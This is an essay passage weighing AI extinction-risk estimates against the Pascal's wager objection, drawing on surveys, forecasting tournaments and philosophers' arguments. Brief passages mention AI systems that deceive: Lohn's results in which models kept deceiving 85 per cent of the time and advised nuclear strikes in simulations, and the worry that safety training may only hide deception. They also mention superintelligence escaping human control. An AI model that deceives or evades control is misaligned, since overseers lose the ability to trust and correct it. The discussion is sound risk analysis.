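Surveys do not show that AI researchers have become steadily more pessimistic, although many people believe they have. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2 per cent in the separate 2019 survey, and 5 per cent in both 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of respondents who answered 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The publication venues added in 2023 do not explain the fall, because respondents from those venues held much the same opinions as respondents from the original two. The mean answer to the direct question about extinction barely changed.

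Older results do not show a rise either. The more technical groups in Müller and Bostrom's 2013 survey gave figures of 6 to 8 per cent, close to the 2023 mean of 9 per cent. The survey's overall figure of 18 per cent may not mean that researchers were more worried then, because it is a mean that includes the conference participants. The questions and definitions differ, and the early groups were very small, so the comparison is rough.

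Respondents did change their minds about when advanced AI would arrive. In 2022 their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 that date moved up to 2047. They did not consider the technology more dangerous as a result. They had become less hopeful since 2016, however, with the median probability of an extremely good outcome falling from 20 to 10 per cent. The share who wanted society to give priority to safety research rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023, although the stated risk did not change over the same period.

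But the series ends in October 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the series can't show whether researchers would still answer 5 per cent.

### The 2023 statement and individual estimates

When Kruel and Karnofsky wrote their critiques, the best-known public warnings about AI risk came from a small charity and a few philosophers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern AI, and the heads of several leading AI companies.

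The statement made it much harder to dismiss the worry as one held only by outsiders, but it contains no probability. A person could sign it because they thought extinction likely, or because they thought it very unlikely but multiplied that probability by the stakes, which is the reasoning critics object to. Distinguishing the two requires looking at what individuals have said.

Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI leading to human extinction within 30 years. Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023 that the probability of a catastrophic outcome was around 20 per cent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on a podcast in October 2023 that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation might be between 10 and 25 per cent. He included misuse by people and conflict between nations as well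 as failures of the AI itself, and he did not specify a period. In 2011, when he worked out Karnofsky's formula, Amodei had thought most of the extreme technologies that people worried about were fairly far off. The public debate therefore changed partly because some people already in it changed their minds, and not only because new people joined.

More recent figures from people who work on AI are higher still. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for extinction within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without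 giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has the highest figure, which Field gives as 99 per cent.

These numbers do not measure the same thing. Someone who expects governments to step in could accept Williams's 70 per cent and still consider the overall risk modest. These people are also not a fair sample of researchers, because interviewers tend to ask those already known to be worried, and a high figure makes a better headline.

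Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known researcher who dismisses the risk. In October 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival was "complete B.S." Field describes LeCun's probability as effectively zero and cites a 2023 post for a figure below 1 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at less than 0.01 per cent, alongside a scenario in which people choose not to build unfriendly AI.

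Which of those two figures is closer to LeCun's view matters a great deal for the Pascal's wager objection. A risk of 0.9 per cent is below 1 per cent, but an airline with that record would lose about one flight in 110. Even 0.01 per cent is a trillion times the probability at which Pascal hands over his wallet in Bostrom's story. To call the argument Pascalian, a critic needs a number far below the ones usually attributed to LeCun, or a reason to take his "effectively zero" literally. LeCun's own objection is simpler, because he thinks the scenario is wrong and doesn't need the comparison with Pascal's wager to say so.

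### What the estimates do to the objection

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) uses these estimates to answer the objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a response to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. His title refers to the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Managers had overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's engineers put the risk of disaster at about 1 in 100 launches, while its managers said they aimed for 1 in 100,000.

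Price wanted a much stricter standard for a technology that might cause human extinction. He estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and proposed that rate as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. The median researcher's estimate of 5 per cent is half a million times higher.

Price saw that his rule is open to the Pascal's mugging objection. If a large enough disaster justifies caution at a low enough probability, the rule could forbid almost anything. He called this "a reasonable point" and said that any practical answer would have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thought the objection "isn't really relevant" to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

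That reply is sound only if the claimed probabilities are roughly right. Price's rule has no lower limit of its own. If researchers came to agree that the risk was 1 in 5 million, it would still exceed his aviation standard, and he would have to defend acting on a minute probability because the stakes are so high. He also notes that major figures disagree about the risk, so an appeal to expertise cannot settle the matter alone. But he argues that the two sides do not carry the same burden of proof. Wrongly dismissing a threat to humanity does far more damage than wrongly investigating one, so an expert who wants to set the concern aside needs to be extremely confident.

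In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, defends the standard argument that a superintelligent AI could have almost any goal and would be beyond human control. Vincent Müller, who had run the 2012–13 survey with Bostrom, and Michael Cannon had objected that an AI intelligent enough to escape our control could also reflect on its goals and see that killing everyone is wrong.

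Häggström replied that an AI would judge any new goal by the goals it already had, and so would usually keep its existing ones. He allowed one exception. An AI might reform itself if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and whoever knows them must act on them. He was sceptical that all three were true but could not rule it out, so he gave the combination a probability somewhere between zero and one. This possibility reduced the risk to humanity but did not eliminate it.

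An argument that showed only that the probability of catastrophe is above zero would deserve the comparison with Pascal, since that probability could be one in a quadrillion. Häggström added in a footnote that "nonzero" tends to suggest "very small", that he did not mean it that way, and that he was not making "Pascal's Wager-type arguments". His own probability for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in the next 100 years was close to the 10 per cent that the philosopher Toby Ord had given in 2020. That estimate does not come from his argument about goals, which shows only that one argument for putting the risk at zero fails. For the estimate, he refers readers to a book of his in Swedish.

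Even if these researchers are all too worried and the true baseline risk is 1 per cent, a fifth of the usual survey median, the objection's claim that "the probability is tiny" is false of the catastrophe itself. A 1 in 100 chance of losing everyone alive is an expected loss of about 80 million lives, and governments routinely prepare for disasters that are less likely and far less deadly. Anyone who still thinks the danger is too remote to consider has to argue that the true figure is thousands or millions of times lower than the median researcher believes.

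Surveys of AI researchers cannot establish whether the objection's other two premises are true: that the case for safety work depends on astronomical stakes, and that people should reject arguments that do. A critic can also accept Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and still say that an individual's chance of making a difference, which none of these surveys covered, is tiny.

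## Whether the stated probabilities are evidence

Surveys show that worried researchers don't all put the probability of catastrophe very low, but a critic can still say that they have no basis for their numbers. Szabo complained in 2012 about bets on poor evidence, and Matthews in 2015 about invented figures, but both had minute probabilities in mind. Recent critics say the same about probabilities of 1, 5 or 20 per cent. This objection differs from the one about Pascal's mugger, because if someone made up a figure of 5 per cent, the true probability might be tiny, but it might also be 50 per cent.

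### One per cent on a bold claim

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be one of humanity's main priorities, depends on bold claims that its supporters have not backed up. One is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and then stay very low. A little algebra shows why a longtermist needs it. Suppose instead that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. Someone who cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting through it by *f* × *r*, so the gain is:

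- (*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

If later centuries are just as dangerous as this one, removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century. The gain becomes astronomical only if later centuries are far safer, or worth far more, than this one.

Thorstad had concluded in 2022 that the time of perils hypothesis was probably false. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replied that "probably false" is not enough. Say that a donor gives 99 per cent credence to a model of the future in which a project does 1 unit of good, and 1 per cent to a model in which it does a million:

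- contribution of the low-stakes model: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- contribution of the high-stakes model: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000
- expected value: about 10,001

The donor is nearly sure that little is at stake, yet the expected value is 10,000 times what the more credible model implies. Raising confidence in that model to 99.9 per cent still leaves an expected value of about 1,001. Chappell concluded that anyone who wants to rule out high stakes must show that the high-stakes model is vanishingly unlikely. He drew on a 2010 paper in which Toby Ord and others pointed out that when an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, the argument may be far more likely to be flawed than the disaster is to happen by its own estimate.

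In December 2025 Thorstad gave this kind of reply a name, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. Someone plays the gambit when they answer doubts about a claim by giving it a modest-sounding probability, with no new evidence, and then let the stakes do the rest. The donor's sum shows how much depends on that number:

| Credence in the high-stakes model | Expected value |
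|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 101 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1.001 |

If nobody has evidence that favours one row over another, the answer only reflects which row the donor picked. One per cent may be a very generous probability for a detailed claim about the next million years, even though it sounds cautious next to 99. According to Thorstad, the ambitious versions of the time of perils hypothesis require that the risk be perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years.

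His other argument updates the many gods objection to Pascal's wager. Anyone can make up further claims with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. The sensible response is to call this wildly implausible, and Thorstad says he would happily put its probability below 10^−100. Nobody should try to balance it with an equally large cheerful scenario, because people could keep inventing scenarios forever. Most bold claims about the far future must have very low probabilities, because they contradict one another and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. At most a hundred of them can have a probability of 1 per cent each.

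Thorstad also warns that repeating the gambit sharply reduces the expected value. If a longtermist assigns a 1 per cent probability to each of the time of perils, an enormous future population and a controversial decision theory, the expected value is divided by a million, provided the three doubts are independent. A dozen such steps would divide it by 10^24. That would eliminate most claimed advantages over ordinary charity, though not one that starts from Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives.

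Chappell objected in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. Chappell had used the 1 per cent figure to illustrate how expected value works, and had said in a footnote that people may give a claim a vanishingly low probability if they sincerely think it deserves one, which is how he himself dismisses Pascal's muggers. He is right on the narrow point that a claim that is probably false can still dominate an expected value. Thorstad answered that academic readers already know this, and that he leaves it to them to decide how improbable the hypothesis is.

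Chappell and Thorstad still disagree about who has to argue first. Chappell thinks that demanding extensive evidence only from the other side is "stacking the deck", since people reasonably differ about what is implausible before anyone has argued for it. He finds it much harder to believe that humanity could not possibly settle other star systems within two thousand years, an assumption he attributes to Thorstad. Another commenter, David Mathers, thought that carols were a poor comparison, because the time of carols is far more specific than a long period of safety and few people want it, whereas most people want humanity to survive and will keep working towards that. These are real reasons to think a long period of safety more likely than the time of carols, and they are the kind of argument Thorstad asked for, but they don't establish whether its probability is 1 per cent or one in a million.

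A commenter on Chappell's post, Toby Crisford, at first suspected that the 1 per cent itself depended on an extreme claim. If humanity is to last for millions of centuries, the risk in nearly all of them must be minute, and it seems overconfident to say so in advance. He then found a model that avoids this problem, in which a humanity that has reached century N has a 1/N chance of dying out in it. Starting from the second century, the chance of getting past century N is also 1/N, and the expected number of centuries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, a sum that grows without limit. But it grows very slowly, reaching only about 17 over a billion years, which is 10 million centuries. On that model the future is astronomically valuable only if later centuries are also worth vastly more than this one, for example because people have spread to other stars.

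All of this concerns how much would be lost in a catastrophe, and Thorstad's criticism is strongest on this point. The time of perils has no bearing on whether AI could kill the people now alive. Thorstad also doubts that AI could do this, but a researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent may have reasons for that figure, and so has not necessarily played the gambit.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

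Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that no reasons the researcher could give would support a number. They point out that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, because governments owe people a justification before restricting what they may do. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using it.

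One way to justify a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for an AI catastrophe, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has already caused would not help either. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably produce a very low figure, but it would describe today's technology, not the future systems that people fear.

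The alternative is to calculate the probability from a theory, which works for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, while physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would darken the sky and destroy agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far less reliable, and it doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

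That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They ask whether a forecaster's record could show who is right about AI, since people do trust forecasters with good records. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always knows the true probability of an event, and another, G, who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1 per cent. G's habit affects only about one event in a hundred, and lowers G's score very little even then, so F's average score is better by only about one part in 10,000. Each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before the difference could be distinguished from luck under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger and still have an excellent record.

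Those numbers depend on the set-up, in which F and G forecast different events, few of them rare. If both forecast the same events, and each event had a true probability below 1 per cent, F would have roughly a 95 per cent chance of being ahead on the logarithmic score after about a thousand events. Researchers can therefore test people on rare events, but not on AI catastrophes, and someone who judges flood risk well may have no special insight into superintelligence.

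Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages higher estimates. A forecaster who gives an event no chance suffers an infinite penalty if it happens, so anyone unsure between several low numbers does better to report a higher one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that forecasters might guess too low for other reasons, but leave those aside because they think people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. Price had put that burden on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger, but neither view about who should have to persuade whom is evidence about AI.

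They discuss Pascal's wager near the end of their essay. If extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents all future lives, they write, preventing it becomes everyone's top priority all the time, however unlikely it is. They add that even if one counts only the billions of people alive today, a 1 per cent risk would justify drastic measures, perhaps including a halt to AI development. But they deny that anyone has a sound estimate putting the risk at 1 per cent.

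### Replies to the charge of unreliability

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In a comment on their essay, one reader suggested that, because the risk is uncertain, the same policies should also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely. That is a judgement about how a policy changes the risk, and it is no better supported by a reference class than the forecasts they reject.

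Chappell added, in his comments to Thorstad, that someone who refuses to give any probability usually ends up acting as if it were zero. A minister who decides that p(doom) is unknowable still has to sign or veto a safety law. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she works for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends probabilities for unique events on practical grounds. She argues that giving a number makes a forecaster accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress well, and that numbers can be used alongside scenario planning and verbal predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree about progress, since they recommend forecasting AI's milestones and economic effects, but it is difficult to get from those forecasts to a probability of extinction.

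A newer proposal, in Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, keeps the stated probability and adds two figures to it. Lohn illustrates them with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A fair guess at the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. But you have positive evidence for only one star in six sides, so what Lohn calls your Belief is 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

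Lohn would ask an AI expert for three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 is claiming to know a great deal, while one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 is claiming to know almost nothing. Both report a p(doom) of 25 per cent if they divide up the ignorance in proportion to the other two numbers. This supports much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because it shows that a stated probability can have almost no evidence behind it. But such a number is also a poor reason for reassurance. The second expert gives catastrophe a Belief of only 0.001, but a Plausibility, which is Belief plus ignorance, of 0.997. Lohn's method does not tell a government what to do about a danger with those values.

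In a survey of the public connected with the forecasting tournament described below, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages gave extinction risks about a million times lower. This finding supports the sceptics about numbers more than any thought experiment does. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, commented on its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the size of the effect was surprising. The employee expected a weaker effect among experts, most of whom already had considered views, and among practised forecasters. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could matter.

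### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events up to about two years ahead. Their estimates and those of AI experts might converge if the two groups argued for months with money at stake. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, tried this in a tournament between June and October 2022. Shortly before, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Karger is now the institute's research director, and Tetlock helped organise the tournament.

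The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports forecasts by 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on 172 questions covering AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and organisers rewarded them for accurate predictions and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, so for the distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays participants for predicting one another's answers. The median forecast for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters.

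The two groups differed most over AI. Their estimates of the chance that it causes human extinction by 2100 were:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of about eight, and a fairly worried expert's answer was more than a hundred times that of a fairly relaxed superforecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The format may partly explain this. Former participants described hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and waits of a week or more for a reply, and one had wanted to set up calls to examine the disagreements properly. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that discussion cannot change people's minds much when there is so little evidence to discuss.

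The experts were not typical of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Some 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and those who stayed were willing to spend months debating existential risk. The participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. That may reflect good judgement, or only a good sense of what the group thought.

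The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. It reported that the concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Much of their disagreement came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

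### Who has been right so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
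|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups had expected less progress in AI, and the superforecasters had expected much less. But the domain experts were less accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of clean hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Most importantly, a person's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any existential risk.

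Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because research had found that superforecasters predict better than subject experts. The scores weaken that advice for AI. But they are not a reason to believe the experts' 3 per cent instead, because the people who forecast best were no more worried than the rest.

The pattern has continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a year and a half of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI who had expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end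 of 2026. AI reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem on a par with the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters that summer had given AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one within the year.

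The fact that people were wrong about AI progress does not show that they are also wrong about extinction. For powerful AI to cause extinction, people would also have to lose control of it (or misuse it catastrophically) and then fail to recover, and Todd's review does not score forecasts of either step. Most of the forecasters who underestimated progress, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, so they did not underestimate every kind of change.

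The effect of the superforecasters' mistake depends partly on how likely they thought powerful AI was. Suppose their 0.38 per cent was the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100, multiplied by the chance that it then causes extinction. If they had put the first chance at 50 per cent, learning that powerful AI was certain to arrive would only double their estimate, to 0.76 per cent. It would raise their estimate to the experts' 3 per cent only if they had given powerful AI about a one-in-eight chance of arriving this century. Faster progress might also raise the chance of extinction by leaving less time for precautions, but judging that requires a view of how societies respond to danger, which benchmark scores don't provide.

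### What could change the estimates

To move from 0.12 per cent to 20 per cent, a person would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. Four independent findings, each four times as likely if the danger is real, would be enough. So a modest body of good evidence could close the large gap between the sceptics and the concerned, if both sides agreed on how to interpret each finding.

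Lohn cites two results as the beginnings of such evidence. In one, models that had started to deceive continued to do so 85 per cent of the time. In the other, models advised using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Both results measure something that was previously unknown. But Lohn adds that experts still do not know when a model would start deceiving people outside a test, or how society would respond. The simulations also resembled the two-sided rivalry of about 1958 to 1962 more than today's world, and nobody knows how far leaders would defer to an AI's advice. A worried reader takes the 85 per cent as a sign that deception is hard to remove once it appears. A sceptic answers that researchers built the test to bring deception out, and would have seen much the same from models that pose no threat. To settle this, experimenters would have to show how often models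 deceive when nobody has set them up to do it, and whether ordinary safety training makes deception rarer or only hides it better.

Even with good evidence of danger, a legislature needs to know how much a law would lower the risk. A single p(doom) doesn't measure this, because it already includes a guess about what people will do. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if people were certain to deflect any asteroid, the risk from asteroids would be close to zero, yet it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to deflect them. Forecasting programs now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander reports that they did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The institute's researchers are now studying the problem in *Freeciv*,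 a strategy game about building civilisations, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

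## The chance that one person or project makes the difference

Donors and researchers, like legislatures, need to know how much their own contribution would lower the risk. Thornley's story of the stranger who offers to fix God's coin shows how little the baseline tells them. The passer-by gives the stranger a 1 in a bajillion chance of being able to fix the coin, and the stranger answers that the toss will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. Half the time the coin would have landed on heads anyway, so the wallet buys:

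- 10 bajillion people × 1/2 × 1/bajillion = 5 expected rescues

If hell were certain, the answer would be 10, which is only double the earlier result. The passer-by's guess about the stranger, however, could be wrong by any factor. The case for AI safety work has the same structure. If someone's p(doom) rises from 5 to 50 per cent, they have a reason to value a contribution ten times as highly, provided it removes the same fraction of the risk. But estimates of that fraction differ by far more than a factor of ten.

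### One in a million

Suppose again that 10,000 people lower the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9, so that each of them, with an equal share, has one chance in a million of averting it. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected lives each. The field might achieve much less:

| Fall in the risk | Each person's chance | Expected lives per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
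| 0.1 points | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 0.01 points | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 0.0001 points | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |

GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so someone who gives them $10,000 a year for 40 years saves about 80 people. A safety career saves a hundred times as many in expectation if the field reduces the risk by a full percentage point, but only the same number if the field reduces it by a hundredth of a point. The argument therefore holds without counting future generations, provided the field is reasonably effective.

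Equal shares give an average, and a person deciding whether to join needs to know what one more recruit would add. In one advocate's model, 350 people work on AI safety, an ideal field of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and every doubling of the field helps by the same amount. The next recruit then lowers the risk by:

- 0.2 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000) = about 50 in a million

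Once the field has 10,000 people, the same formula gives less than 2 in a million. People also differ in ability. If the first 350 have lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, their average contribution is 286 in a million. But if a tenth of them produce nine tenths of the benefit, the median is about 31 in a million. Newcomers who have no idea how good they will be can reasonably use the average. Those who have reason to think they will be ordinary should use something closer to the median.

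A person's share of the credit can also be a misleading measure of the difference they made. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Jacinta, who sees a drowning child and jumps in before a stronger rescuer can, because she wants to be the one who helps. She may get the credit for the rescue, but she has made it less likely to succeed. Similarly, a researcher who takes a job that a better candidate would have filled may get credit for the work while making it less likely to succeed.

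Thornley is optimistic about an individual's chance of making the difference because almost everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. But if each person in a four-step chain has a 1 in 100 chance of influencing the next, the chance of influencing the leader is 1 in 100 million. People who want the opposite policy are also just as closely connected to these leaders.

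*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* estimated in 2011 that each dollar spent on safety papers lowers the risk by 3 in a billion. It concluded that the work would be an extraordinary bargain unless a further penalty cut the estimate by a factor of at least a thousand, and it found no such penalty. A reader soon suggested two smaller penalties in the comments. The reader argued that another researcher would probably have the same crucial insight before a careful one could use it safely, which divides the benefit by about 10, and that most of the researchers whom the papers persuaded would still not be careful enough, which divides it by another 30. These reduce the estimate to 1 in 100 billion per dollar, or about $14 for each life saved. That would still be remarkably cheap, but the reader was guessing too, and called the inputs "crazy numbers". Nobody in the discussion had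 data to show whether the remaining error was a factor of two or a million.

### Votes, engines and house fires

People often act on chances as small as these without anyone calling it a Pascal's wager. A vote changes the result of an election only if the other votes are tied or within one of a tie. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated the chance of this a week before the 2008 US presidential election. It multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the probability that the state would be tied in that case. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. Voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had the best chance, about 1 in 10 million. Even that is a tenth of the chance that the researcher in the example will avert a catastrophe.

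The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the chance of one vote deciding an election is rarely much smaller than 1 in the number of voters. The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses the argument in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). Suppose that *n* people vote and the underdog wins with probability *q*. About *n*/2 of the possible results are wins for the underdog, so their average probability is 2*q*/*n*. If the distribution of results has a single peak, on the favourite's side, a tie is at least as likely as that average. With 10 million voters and an underdog who has a 20 per cent chance, a vote therefore has at least a 1 in 25 million chance of being decisive. The bound is useless when the underdog has almost no chance of winning. It also applies only to elections with a single count, not to the American system of separate contests in each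 state.

Ord explains why a small probability need not make voting pointless. As the electorate grows, the chance that one vote decides the result falls in proportion, but the number of people the result affects rises in proportion. These changes cancel out, so voting is worthwhile roughly when the average citizen would gain more from electing the better candidate than the voter loses by going to the polling station.

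Aviation safety also relies on precautions that almost never matter. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. A pilot who skipped one rehearsal would very probably never cause a crash, since the aircraft can land on its other engine and the pilot might handle the failure without that practice. Most people would still rather fly with a pilot who had rehearsed.

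The comparison with home insurance is of limited use because the policy pays whenever the house burns down, so the probability that buying it makes a difference is the probability of a fire. A high p(doom) would answer the objection if a contribution to AI safety worked the same way, but such a contribution is more like the pilot's rehearsal, which helps only when the danger arrives and nothing else would have prevented the disaster.

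These comparisons show that a one in a million chance is not too small to act on, but not that a safety researcher has such a chance. Forecasters can estimate the value of a vote because they have polls and a long record of elections. In 2024, for example, Nate Silver's forecast simulated the US presidential election 40,000 times. Shifting the margin in Pennsylvania by one point, or about 68,000 votes, raised Kamala Harris's chance of winning by about two percentage points, or around 1 in 3.4 million per vote. The example of the safety field also divides a large group's effect among its members, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate that effect.

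Voting also takes an hour, while a research career takes decades. One commenter accepted that a safety researcher might have a 50 in a million chance of averting catastrophe and still called the career Pascalian. Another replied that nobody would call a lottery Pascalian if it had the same 1 in 20,000 chance of winning and a positive expected return. The first said that it depends on how much of your life you have to stake, and was willing to call a career in nuclear policy Pascalian too. The size of the commitment does matter. If a career lasts 80,000 hours and has a one in a million chance of success, an hour of it has a 1 in 80 billion chance, less than a thousandth of the average American's chance of deciding the 2008 election.

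But that comparison is about how much a person gives up for each, and a critic who objects only to the low probability should find the vote more troubling than the career. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. He would not take on a long-term project for a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world, though he sometimes avoided dangers that were just as unlikely. By that standard, he would also have to reject the career if he considered only one researcher's chance of making the difference.

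### When the work might do harm

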